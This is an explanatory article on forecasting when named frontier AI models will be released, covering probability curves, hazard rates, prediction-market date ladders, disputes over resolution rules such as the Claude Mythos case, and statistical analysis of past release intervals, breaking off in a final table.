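# Forecasting when a named frontier AI model will be released

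## What does a release-date forecast consist of?

A release-date forecast assigns probabilities to the dates on which a particular AI model might become available to the public. Most such forecasts concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. Developers often announce the launch date only shortly beforehand. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI still officially described its Astra model as "available soon" (Hari, 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*), and the launch began two days later. Until a date is announced, people have to estimate it, and several websites collect such estimates or let people bet on the date.

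A brokerage strategist quoted in The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) says investors use prediction-market prices to speculate and to manage financial risk. Businesses that build on these models could plan around a date. It is less clear that officials or editors pay attention, since most news outlets still do not cite such odds, according to the Astral Codex Ten column *Mantic Monday*.

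### From training run to public release

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. A neural network processes a very large amount of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, when its output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Post-training then turns the pretrained network into a usable product. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. The same experts found that, since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from making models bigger. This makes releases harder to forecast, because a developer can release a noticeably better model without a new pretraining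 run, leaving outsiders no large, expensive event to count from.

The developer's staff then test what the model can do and how it misbehaves, and outside specialists may get access before launch. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. If the results are bad, the developer may train the model further or delay it while engineers add safeguards, so the stages do not always happen in order, and their length varies a good deal from model to model. Performance on tests before launch does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, so a cautious developer has a reason to release the model gradually even when the results are good.

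In a restricted release, only organisations or testers whom the developer has approved get access. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic opened its model Claude Mythos to a few trusted companies in early April 2026, then released Claude Fable, a more limited model from the same family, to the public on 9 June.

Public release, the last stage, means anyone who signs up or pays can use the model without individual approval. The wait between the two can be much shorter than it was for Anthropic's customers. OpenAI gave Astra, by then named GPT-6 Astra, to a limited number of organisations first and promised it to paying subscribers within days, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Subscribers and developers got GPT-6.2 Astra with no wait, on the day it was announced,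 17 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

A forecast has to state whether it concerns a new generation or a point release, and what counts as a release, because bettors have disagreed about both. A generation is a release that its developer presents as a new major version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 after GPT-5. A point release is an update within a generation, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this update scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

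### The forecast as a curve

Call the release day T. A complete forecast gives, for every date t, the probability that the release has happened by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

F(t) is the cumulative probability that the model will be released by date t. It never falls as t moves later, because a model that is out by 1 October is also out by 1 November. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%. Half the probability lies between the quartiles, so the distance between them is a measure of how unsure the forecaster is.

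The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users for exactly such a curve. One of them, exmateriae (2025), in *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, put the question two weeks after GPT-5 came out, and by October 2025 the 16 people who had answered had a combined median of 9 March 2027. A copy of an older question, by lbiii (2024), in *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, shows the range that went with that median: 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. If those are the quartiles, which is what Metaculus normally displays, the middle half of the forecast covered almost 15 months. It was also lopsided, with 164 days from the lower quartile to the median and 281 from the median to the upper quartile. Lopsidedness of this kind is what one would expect, since a release can slip by years but cannot come earlier than today. (GPT-6 Astra in fact came before the lower quartile.)

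A second way to describe the same curve is by its hazard, the chance that the release happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet. For a period from t₁ to t₂,

hazard = (F(t₂) − F(t₁)) / (1 − F(t₁))

The denominator is the probability that the model is still unreleased when the period starts. Suppose the hazard is 10% every month. The chance of no release after seven months is 0.9⁷, about 48%, so F has just passed one half, and after a year it is 72%. With a constant hazard, the expected remaining wait is the same after six months without a release as on the first day. Real hazards change over time. They should be close to zero during pretraining and rise once testing nears its end, and much of the work in forecasting a release is judging how far through this process a model is.

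F(t) need not ever reach 100%, because a developer can drop a model, skip its version number, or keep it restricted for good. The comparisons on OpenAI's launch page show that its most capable line went from GPT-6 Astra straight to GPT-6.2 Astra, and that only the cheaper Sol model had a 6.1. A forecast for a public GPT-6.1 Astra would have been for a release that never happened. Bettors saw Claude Mythos as a similar case. On 2 September 2026, nearly three months after Fable, Hari found them pricing a Mythos release before 2027 at only 13 to 14 cents on the dollar.

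If q is the probability of no release, and G(t) is the curve on the assumption that the model does ship, then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

With q at 10%, the curve flattens out at 90%. The median also moves later, because F reaches 50% only when G reaches 56%, and if q is above one half there is no median date. Question formats can hide q. On Metaculus, a date question may have an open upper end, where forecasters put all their probability beyond the last date on offer, whether they expect the model in the distant future or never. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than 29 March 2022.

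### Reading a date ladder

Betting sites usually sell yes-or-no contracts rather than asking for a curve. Each contract pays a dollar if the release happens by its deadline and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 60%. A set of these contracts on the same release, each with a later deadline, is a date ladder, and each contract's price gives one point on F(t).

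Suppose a contract on release before 1 October trades at 60 cents and one on release before 1 November trades at 75 cents. The second contract pays whenever the first does, and also if the release comes in October. The implied probability of an October release is therefore the difference, 15%. The remaining 25% covers release in November or later, or no release at all.

The hazard for October is 15 / 40, or 37.5%, rather than 15%, because it is conditional on September ending without a release. The probability of no release grows in the same way. If it was 10% at the outset and the model is still unreleased, it rises to 10 / 40, or 25%, on 1 October and to 10 / 25, or 40%, by 1 November. It can rise without anything having gone wrong at the company, because the earlier dates have been ruled out.

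A real ladder works the same way. The table below shows August 2026 prices for GPT-6 on Polymarket, a large betting site, taken from Orrery's tracker page *GPT-6 released by…?*. The last two columns are calculated from those prices.

| Period | Price of the contract that ends with it | Probability of release in the period | Hazard over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 21 August | 2 cents | 2% | 2% |
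| 22–31 August | 11 cents | 9% | 9% |
| September | 43 cents | 32% | 36% |
| October–December | 84 cents | 41% | 72% |
| Later or never | no contract | 16% | |

October to December looks like the most likely period because it covers three months. Its 72% hazard works out to about 35% a month, practically the same as September's. Traders as a group were treating the release as about equally likely in each month from September on, provided it had not yet happened.

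The median has to be estimated because no rung is priced at 50 cents. Linear interpolation between the September and December rungs gives 16 October, while assuming a constant hazard between them gives a date nearer 10 October. The rungs are too far apart to estimate the median to the day.

Interpreting a price also requires accounting for the time left on the contract. In late April 2026 the same end-of-year contract stood at 84 cents, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, exactly its price in August. About four months had passed without a GPT-6 release, so at the hazard implied in April the price should have fallen to a little over 60 cents. For it to stay at 84, traders must have raised their estimate of the hazard considerably.

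Prices only approximate probabilities. Buyers and sellers quote different prices, and the displayed percentage may not be a price at which anyone can trade. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, one outcome showed 65.5% while a Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No cost 37.3 cents. The displayed figure is the midpoint between 68.3 and the 62.7 implied by the No price (100 minus 37.3). Traders also pay small fees. Hari calculates that the fee for 100 contracts at 88 cents on Kalshi, another betting exchange, is about 74 cents.

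Thin trading is the larger worry, particularly for contracts with distant dates. The December contract in the table had about $287 of trading in 24 hours, compared with about $7,800 for the September contract. Hari also found that on 2 September 2026, sellers on Kalshi's GPT-6 market were asking 94 cents for a release before November and 93 cents for one before 2027. He attributed this to a shortage of orders for the later contract. That is surely right, because any release before November is also before 2027, so no coherent forecast could make the earlier release more likely.

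### Where the forecasts come from

Four venues supply most of the public numbers.

- **Metaculus** involves no trading. Users enter probabilities directly, the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores everyone once the answer is in. For a release date this yields the whole curve, where a ladder gives a handful of points, but the crowd may be small: 16 people for GPT-6 in October 2025, against 113 for GPT-5.
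- **Manifold** runs a market in play money, so prices move as they do on a betting exchange but a wrong bet costs the trader nothing real.
- **Polymarket** takes real money and runs on a blockchain. It was historically based offshore, as *Mantic Monday* explains, and now directs traders in the United States to a separate site.
- **Kalshi** also takes real money, and operates as an exchange under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. The regulator's own register, CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), lists Kalshi's contract on a model named GPT-6 as a binary option, with an entry dated 28 March 2025.

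Two venues can show different probabilities for what looks like the same event because they use different resolution rules, the written conditions that settle a question. For example, Polymarket's GPT-6 contract excluded closed betas and any model with a label like GPT-5.5, but accepted access through an open waiting list.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 60% on an event that happens:

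(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.36. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. A ladder's score is the average of the Brier scores of its rungs.

For scale, the Metaculus community scored 0.108 on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021. Such averages depend heavily on when the forecasts are taken. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring metaculus community predictions* pointed out that the site's record showed 0.092 counting only the forecasts standing at resolution, and 0.126 counting forecasts from all times. This gap is likely to matter for model launches, where the final forecast may come after the company has effectively announced the date.

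## What counts as the release of a named model?

A question such as "Will OpenAI release GPT-6 by 31 December?" combines three events. OpenAI has to ship a model to somebody, open it to the public, and give it a name that the resolution rules accept. Let S stand for shipping by the deadline, A for passing the question's access test by then, and N for having a name that counts. Then

P(Yes) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(N | S and A)

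where the bar means "given that". Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the model will ship in time, 90% sure that the public will get it in time if it ships, and 80% sure of the name. The question then deserves only about 65%, and a forecaster who thought about shipping alone would be 25 points too high.

A delayed model may still arrive by a later deadline, but a developer that has settled on another name may never use the expected one. Part of the risk of a different name therefore belongs in the probability of no release.

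### Public access

The gap between shipping and public access can be long enough to affect how a contract resolves. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026, and Hari dates their general availability to 9 July. During those 13 days, whether GPT-5.6 counted as "released" depended on which rules one used.

Kalshi, like Polymarket, excludes closed betas. Polymarket accepts an open beta, and Kalshi accepts a model that only buyers of an expensive subscription can use. An older question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023), had a similar test: anyone had to be able to use GPT-5, free or through a paid subscription, before the end of 2023. (The crowd's final forecast was 2%, and it did not happen.)

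Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* has the most elaborate test. GPT-5 had to be open to any paying consumer, or free to everyone, in at least four of nine listed countries. Releasing the text part of the model was enough, but releasing a smaller version ahead of the largest one was not. If OpenAI was still rationing access on the last day, the question resolved Yes only if most existing premium subscribers, counted a week earlier, could use the model. The deadline was midnight in the "anywhere on earth" time zone, seven hours after midnight in New York. Each of these details settles a case that a shorter rule would leave to somebody's judgment.

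At the other extreme, a Manifold question on GPT-6 required only an official announcement and commercial access "for at least some users". A limited preview for paying companies would probably have counted as a release.

Most of these rules don't specify whether a release has to last. A US government directive took Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July. A contract that requires only that the model became available still pays out. Under a rule like Manifold's, which depends on the restrictions in place on the closing date, a market closing on 30 June could have resolved No even though millions of people might have used the model three weeks earlier.

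OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, so its release date could differ by days depending on what kind of access counts. Polymarket had a contract on whether Astra would be released by 3 September, and Hari saw it at 85.5% the afternoon before. Those traders were right about the launch date, but under Polymarket's rules, access for selected organisations alone would not have counted as a release.

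### Which names count

Kalshi's GPT-6 contract pays only on "a model called GPT-6 or greater". "Or greater" allows for OpenAI skipping a number, but the contract doesn't cover a model released under a new brand name.

RAND's question instead had a successor clause, under which an OpenAI model with another name still counted if it was the successor to GPT-4 and not an update such as GPT-4.5. Polymarket's GPT-6 rules, which Orrery reproduces, combine the two approaches. They count a product explicitly named GPT-6 or one "recognized as a successor to GPT-5", as GPT-4 was to GPT-3, but not products labelled "GPT-5.5 or similar". The rules don't specify who must recognise the successor, or whether a model called GPT-5.7 would count if people recognised it as one.

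According to Hari, The Information reported in late July 2026 that OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or give it another GPT-5 number, such as GPT-5.7. The table applies the wording of three GPT-6 forecasting questions to hypothetical launches, assuming each came before the deadline.

| Launch | Polymarket | Kalshi | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6", approved business customers only | No | No | Probably yes |
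| "GPT-6", on the most expensive subscription only | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Astra", open to all subscribers | Arguable | No | No, unless staff also call it GPT-6 |
| "GPT-5.7", open to all subscribers | Probably no | No | No |
| "GPT-7", with no GPT-6 before it | Probably yes | Yes | No |

No two columns agree. A forecaster could hold exactly the same beliefs about OpenAI's plans and owe these three questions three different probabilities.

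When a developer has already disclosed a model, the rules can refer to that model instead of a name. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) counted anything named Astra, such as "GPT-6 Astra", and any model that OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed was the one disclosed on 1 August. A product called just GPT-6 would count only with that confirmation. Kalshi's Astra contract had much the same rule, which applied "regardless of the commercial name".

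### Pricing the name: Astra and GPT-6

Comparing a contract on the model with one on the name makes it possible to work out what traders thought of the name alone. On the afternoon of 2 September 2026, the day before the launch, Kalshi's contract on Astra before 1 October was quoted at 98 to 99 cents (midpoint 98.5), and its contract on GPT-6 before 1 October at 87 to 89 cents (midpoint 88). Hari, who writes for the betting-analysis site Stokastic, took both quotes from the exchange's live order book.

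The two events nest. If OpenAI released "GPT-6 Astra" in September, both contracts would pay. If it released the same model as "Astra" or "GPT-5.7", only the Astra contract would. The remaining possibility, a GPT-6 built on some other model, was very unlikely within four weeks. So practically every future in which the GPT-6 contract paid was also one in which the Astra contract paid, and the chance of the name given a release is the ratio of the prices:

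P(GPT-6 name | Astra released) = 0.88 / 0.985 ≈ 0.89

Astra has an 88% chance of coming out in time as GPT-6, a 10.5% chance of coming out in time under another name, and a 1.5% chance of being late. A trader who paid 12 cents for No on GPT-6 was therefore paying about 1.5 cents for the chance of a delay and 10.5 cents for the chance of a different name.

Dividing the lowest GPT-6 price by the highest Astra price gives 88%, and dividing the highest GPT-6 price by the lowest Astra price gives 91%. Kalshi's mid-September contracts, whose deadlines were two days apart, gave about 89%, and Polymarket's two contracts for 15 September gave 90%. Traders can buy on one site and sell on the other, which pulls the prices together, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the prices were independent. The calculation also assumes that both contracts have the same access test. If the Astra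 contract's test were easier to meet, some of the gap between the prices would reflect doubt about public access.

This method works best for near dates. For releases before 1 November, the midpoints were 93 and 98.5, a ratio of 94%. The deadline should hardly affect the chance that OpenAI would call Astra GPT-6, but a later deadline leaves time for a second model to take the name if Astra did not, which would push the ratio up. Thin trading in the November contract could also have raised it.

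Hari also asked six AI models, giving them the rules and the dated record but no prices. Their median probability for the name was 39%. They gave sensible reasons, citing the July report that OpenAI was undecided and five official posts that mentioned Astra but never GPT-6. The traders' figure had also been unstable. Late that same morning, the division would have given roughly 20%, though OpenAI had published nothing in between. The model launched the next day as GPT-6 Astra, which favours the traders. But one name is very little evidence for judging a method, and events with a 39% chance happen often.

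The same comparison changes how one should read Polymarket's GPT-6 prices from August. Those prices implied a hazard of 36% for September. The Astra contracts, in a copy from the same month, stood at 13% for 31 August and 78% for 30 September, so their hazard for September was

(78 − 13) / (100 − 13) ≈ 75%

The two sets of prices may be several days apart, so the exact difference between them is uncertain, but it is large. Much of the doubt in the GPT-6 price was about what the model would be called. Someone who read the GPT-6 ladder purely as a forecast of timing would have concluded that traders saw September as one of several plausible months, when traders betting on the model itself thought September was by far the most likely.

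### The Claude Mythos dispute

A leak on 26 March 2026 revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, and Polymarket opened a market on its release the next day. Traders eventually put nearly $3 million into the market, according to Fanpage.it. Struct's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) preserves the original rules. A qualifying model had to be open to the public, and it had to be either named "Claude Mythos" or confirmed by Anthropic or credible reporting as the model in the leak.

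On 9 June Anthropic launched two models. For safety reasons, only vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public. Octagon AI (2026), an automated market-analysis service, describes the two as sharing an architecture and a base level of capability, with Fable 5 passing risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. By that account, the public got a closely related model that did not have the Mythos name.

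Shortly after the launch, Polymarket added a sentence to the rules so that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Fanpage.it reports that this infuriated traders, who objected that Fable was much more limited than the model in the leak. It was still unclear who would be paid when that article appeared, a day after the launch.

Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) records that the 9 June contract resolved Yes through UMA, the blockchain-based system that Polymarket uses for settlement, in which holders of a digital token decide ambiguous cases. Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026) shows the contracts with later deadlines at 100% as well. An early release satisfies every later deadline, so holders of Yes on any of these contracts gained and holders of No lost.

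Their complaint seems to have some merit. The original rules already allowed for a different name, so a trader who assumed that only the word "Mythos" mattered had misread them. But that exception covered only *the same model*. The leak concerned a model that Anthropic previewed in April. Octagon AI calls Mythos 5 an updated version of that model, and Fable 5 was the restrained sibling of Mythos 5. One can argue that this is close enough, but "a model of the same class" is a different test from "the same model". Polymarket introduced it after the launch, which seems to be more than a clarification. However, the rules of a companion market, Struct's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10?* (2026), contain the same "Mythos-class" test. If that test was there before the launch, attentive traders had some warning of how Polymarket understood the name.

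Kalshi settled the same launch the other way. Its rules, quoted in ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), required the public release of "A model called Mythos". Traders put the chance of that happening before 1 August at 68% on 3 June and 92% by the time of the announcement, after which it fell to about 10%. Octagon AI counted drops of at least 60 points in all eight of Kalshi's Mythos contracts that day. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) records that the contracts with deadlines from 15 June to 1 September all settled No.

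Someone who correctly predicted that Anthropic would open a Mythos-class model to the public in early June would have won on Polymarket and lost on Kalshi. Traders on both markets had anticipated the launch well. The Kalshi traders were wrong about the combination of name and access, and no insight into Anthropic's training schedule would have corrected that.

The pattern repeated on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to subscribers and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. By then Kalshi had a second market, on the next model in Anthropic's Mythos tier, and its rules listed "Fable" as a qualifying brand. That market paid Yes the same afternoon. The original market stayed open, with a public Mythos before 2027 quoted at 15 to 24 cents. Hari explains the low price with rough numbers of his own. If a new model of this tier is 85% likely by the end of the year, and one public launch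 in four carries the Mythos name, then

0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21

The one-in-four figure is a guess, since both public launches up to then had used the Fable name. But the structure of the estimate is right, and it shows how the contract on a particular name can stay cheap even when the company is very likely to launch something.

### Literal names or successor clauses?

The argument for literal names is that anyone can check them, for example by looking for "GPT-6" on OpenAI's product page, without having to decide what counts as a successor. Traders know before they buy what will settle the contract, and the operator has little reason to add conditions later.

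Conditions added after a market opens are a problem. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (2026) reports a trader's claim that he lost half a million dollars when Polymarket clarified the rules of a $175 million market on a company's bitcoin sales. It also quotes critics who say that a small group of anonymous token holders with a financial stake in the outcomes effectively controls UMA's votes. Such a group has more to decide when a rule needs interpretation.

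But a literal rule lets the developer's choice of name decide the outcome. If OpenAI had called Astra GPT-5.7, Kalshi's GPT-6 contracts would not have paid out after its launch, even though it was the model traders had been waiting for. People usually ask about GPT-6 because they want to know when a much more capable model will arrive, and a branding decision is a poor guide to that. According to Octagon AI, some Kalshi traders made this argument about Fable 5, calling the distinction overly semantic and accusing the exchange of enforcing its rules arbitrarily to avoid paying. Kalshi's literal wording did not prevent the dispute, but it allowed the exchange to answer by pointing to a sentence that had been in the rules from the start.

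Literal rules can be carelessly written too. Solflare, a trading app, has a copy of the Kalshi market titled *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, which lists OpenAI rather than Anthropic as the source that verifies the outcome.

Successor clauses also depend on names more than they appear to. RAND's version separated a successor from an "update (e.g., GPT-4.5)", an example that identifies the update by its number. Polymarket's version would have helped if OpenAI had launched a model called just "Astra", but its exclusion of labels like GPT-5.5 would probably have ruled out a GPT-5.7, however large the improvement. If the aim is to forecast capability, a rule tied to one disclosed model seems better than either. That rule was easy to apply to Astra because OpenAI had announced a specific model and then released it under a name that included "Astra". It was much harder to apply to Mythos,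 because the public got a related but restricted model.

After the dispute, both venues wrote more detailed rules about which models count, including Kalshi's list of brands. Polymarket opened a market on the next Mythos-class model, with rules that begin by classifying Fable 5 as Mythos-class (Struct, *Next Mythos-class model released by August 31, 2026?*, 2026). Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1 released by...?* goes further by naming GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra 6.1 and GPT Astra 7 as qualifying examples, which implies that a GPT-6.2 Astra would also count. It excludes any new snapshot or faster mode of GPT-6 Astra, as well as successors to the Sol, Terra and Luna models, such as a GPT-6.1 Sol.

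## How much does a company's past release schedule tell us?

A forecaster who knows only which company is building a model can still check how long that company usually goes between launches. How much this helps depends on the question. A forecast for a new generation, such as GPT-7, can draw on only four gaps between generations in OpenAI's history since GPT-2, while a forecast for OpenAI's next main release, whatever its number, can draw on six fairly regular gaps from the eleven months to November 2026.

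### OpenAI's generations

| Generation | Launch | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

The dates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. For Astra, the table uses the date of the announcement, not the date subscribers' access began. Axios (2026) covered the announcement the same day in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

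GPT-3's release date depends on what counts as a release. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests models from GPT-2 onwards on tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning, lists it under May 2020, when OpenAI published the research paper. Developers could apply for access from June, but OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. If a release requires open sign-up, the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 becomes 33 months and the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 becomes 16, so the longer gap comes first instead of second.

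The four gaps average about 23 months, which would put GPT-7 in August 2028, but there is little reason to trust that date. If the chance of a new generation arriving were the same every month, regardless of how long ago the last one came out, four gaps totalling 91 months would give a 95% interval for the true average of about 10 to 83 months.

A simpler calculation needs no assumption about the hazard. It assumes only that the next gap is equally likely to take any place when ranked by length with the four past gaps. The next gap then has a 20% chance of being shorter than 13 months, a 20% chance of being longer than 33 months, and a 60% chance of falling in between. For GPT-7, this gives a 60% chance of a launch between October 2027 and June 2029, which is about as precise a forecast as the generation table can support.

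The last three gaps get shorter, from 33 months to 29 to 13, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because three different numbers in random order will be descending one time in six. The steady decline also disappears if GPT-3's release is dated to November 2021, which makes the gaps 33, 16, 29 and 13 months.

In August 2025, a forecaster using this method for GPT-6 would have had three earlier gaps, averaging 26 months, and predicted October 2027. Even the shortest gap would have given December 2026, and Astra came three months before that. The Metaculus crowd's median of March 2027 was closer than the average gap's prediction but still six months late. By the ranking argument, there was a 25% chance of a gap shorter than all three earlier ones, so Astra's date wasn't especially surprising. But a forecaster who predicted the average with a narrow range around it would still have been badly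 wrong.

### OpenAI's main releases

| Release | Launch | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

Epoch's database has the first four dates. For GPT-5.6, the table uses the day of general availability. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how quickly findings about AI models go out of date, gives the same release date. Rojas (2026) confirms the last date in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The six gaps total 341 days and average 57.

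The simplest model is a constant hazard, which makes the launches what statisticians call a Poisson process. With an average gap of 57 days, the chance on any one day is 1 in 57. The chance of thirty days in a row without a launch is (56/57)³⁰, or about 59%, which leaves 41% for a launch within the 30 days. The usual formula, for an average gap μ and a period of t days, gives the same answer:

P(launch within t days) = 1 − e^(−t/μ) = 1 − e^(−30/57) ≈ 0.41

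This forecasting model gives a 41% chance of a release whether the last launch was yesterday or three months ago. That seems wrong for a company that has to build and test each model before launching it, and the gaps between past launches are also evidence against a constant chance.

Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation of the gaps (their typical distance from the average) should equal the average gap, which is about 57 days. The six real gaps have a standard deviation of 18 days. If we hold the first and last launches fixed, a constant hazard would scatter the five launches between them at random over the 341 days, and gaps as even as the real ones would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

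This result doesn't depend much on where the table starts. Adding GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which Epoch dates to 7 August and 13 November 2025, adds gaps of 98 and 28 days. The average barely changes, to 58 days, while the standard deviation rises to 24. If the hazard were constant, eight gaps this even would still occur less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, is arguably not a main release. Removing it from the original table gives an average of 68 days and a standard deviation of 15, which makes a constant hazard look even less plausible.

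A worse problem is that counting only "main" releases removes many of the short gaps, which makes the schedule look more regular than the company's full output. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini only 12 days after GPT-5.4, but the table leaves it out because it is a smaller model. Excluding minor launches is the right choice for a question about the next main release, as long as the question's own rules exclude them too.

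### A hazard that rises

If the gaps are more regular than chance allows, the hazard must be low just after a launch and must rise as the usual interval approaches. A common way to model this is the Weibull distribution:

P(launch within t days of the last one) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the curve to match the average gap, and k sets how steeply the hazard climbs. With k = 1 the hazard is constant. With k = 2 it grows in proportion to the time since the last launch, so it is twice as high on day 60 as on day 30. A k of about 3.5 reproduces the standard deviation of 18 days. The table gives the chance of a launch in the next 30 days, assuming an average gap of 57 days throughout.

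| Days since the last launch | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 20% | 7% |
| 30 | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| 60 | 41% | 66% | 93% |
| 90 | 41% | 78% | over 99% |

The last column fits the six gaps best but is a poor choice for forecasting. It gives a gap of 98 days or more a chance of about 1%, yet OpenAI took 98 days to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, just before the table begins. Six gaps are too few to reliably estimate how regular a company's releases are, and a curve that fits them exactly will give too narrow a range for the seventh. With k = 2, a 98-day gap has a chance of about 10%, which seems much more reasonable. The choice of 2 is a judgment, but some value between 1 and 3.5 is very likely better than either 1 or 3.5.

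The choice changes the forecast considerably. On 17 November 2026, the day GPT-6.2 launched, a forecaster might have estimated the probability that OpenAI would make another main release by 31 December, 44 days later. A constant hazard gives 54%, k = 2 gives 37%, and k = 3.5 gives 24%. Most of the difference comes from the first month, when a constant hazard assigns more probability to another release, though OpenAI has seldom made one so soon.

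The average may also have changed. OpenAI's first three gaps in the table average 44 days, and the last three average 69. Six gaps are too few to establish a slowdown, and one of the long ones occurred because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September (Bloomberg, 2026). But if 69 days is the better guide, the 37% falls to 27%, a correction almost as large as the one for a rising hazard.

### Anthropic and Google

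The same exercise for other companies mostly shows how quickly the data run out.

| Series | Launches | Gaps in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 5 (9 June 2026), 5.1 (1 September), 5.2 (9 November) | 84, 69 |
| Claude Opus, to April 2026 | 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 August), 4.5 (24 November), 4.6 (5 February 2026), 4.7 (16 April) | 75, 111, 73, 70 |
| Gemini, to May 2026 | 2.5 Pro (17 June 2025), 3 Pro (18 November), 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026), 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 154, 93, 89 |

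The Fable 5.2 date comes from Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Opus and Gemini dates come from Epoch.

Two gaps between releases are too few to estimate how regular the Fable series is, and the length of the first is debatable because it drops from 84 days to 62 if counted from Fable 5's return on 1 July. A forecaster could instead use the spread from Anthropic's Opus series, whose gaps average 82 days with a standard deviation of 19. That is probably the best option, though it assumes that Anthropic releases Fable, its most capable line, on a similar timetable to Opus, its second most capable.

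For Google, the difficulty is deciding which releases and dates to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to a faster, cheaper tier than the Pro models, so a series limited to Pro models would leave it out. The table uses the 17 June release of the finished version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the first public previews for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Google released a public preview of 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so counting from preview to preview, the first gap is nearly eight months rather than five.

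A question about "the next Claude" also needs a different table from a question about the next Fable, because the regular spacing of releases within each series disappears when the series are combined. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-size model, 12 days after Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 5 came 21 days after Fable 5.

### Intervals between records

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured something close to a release interval for a different purpose. They were building a simulation of the AI market and needed a realistic pace at which some benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) would publish new scores. They took results from Epoch's archive for eight companies. For each company and each benchmark, they listed the dates t₁, t₂, … on which the company's best score went up, and averaged the time between them:

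K = mean of (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

Suppose a company releases three models, which score 40 in January, 38 in March and 55 in June. The March model doesn't set a record, so there is only one interval between records, the five months from January to June.

Dave and colleagues left out three benchmarks on which trial versions and resubmissions turn up much more often than flagship launches, and a fourth whose questions keep changing. On three older tests that the leading models had more or less mastered, they stopped counting at the last overall record, because later results could only have stretched the intervals. Their figures for the five companies that had led the field at some point since 2023 are these:

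| Company | Record-setting results | Mean interval (months) | Median interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 127 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Anthropic | 117 | 3.08 | 2.88 |
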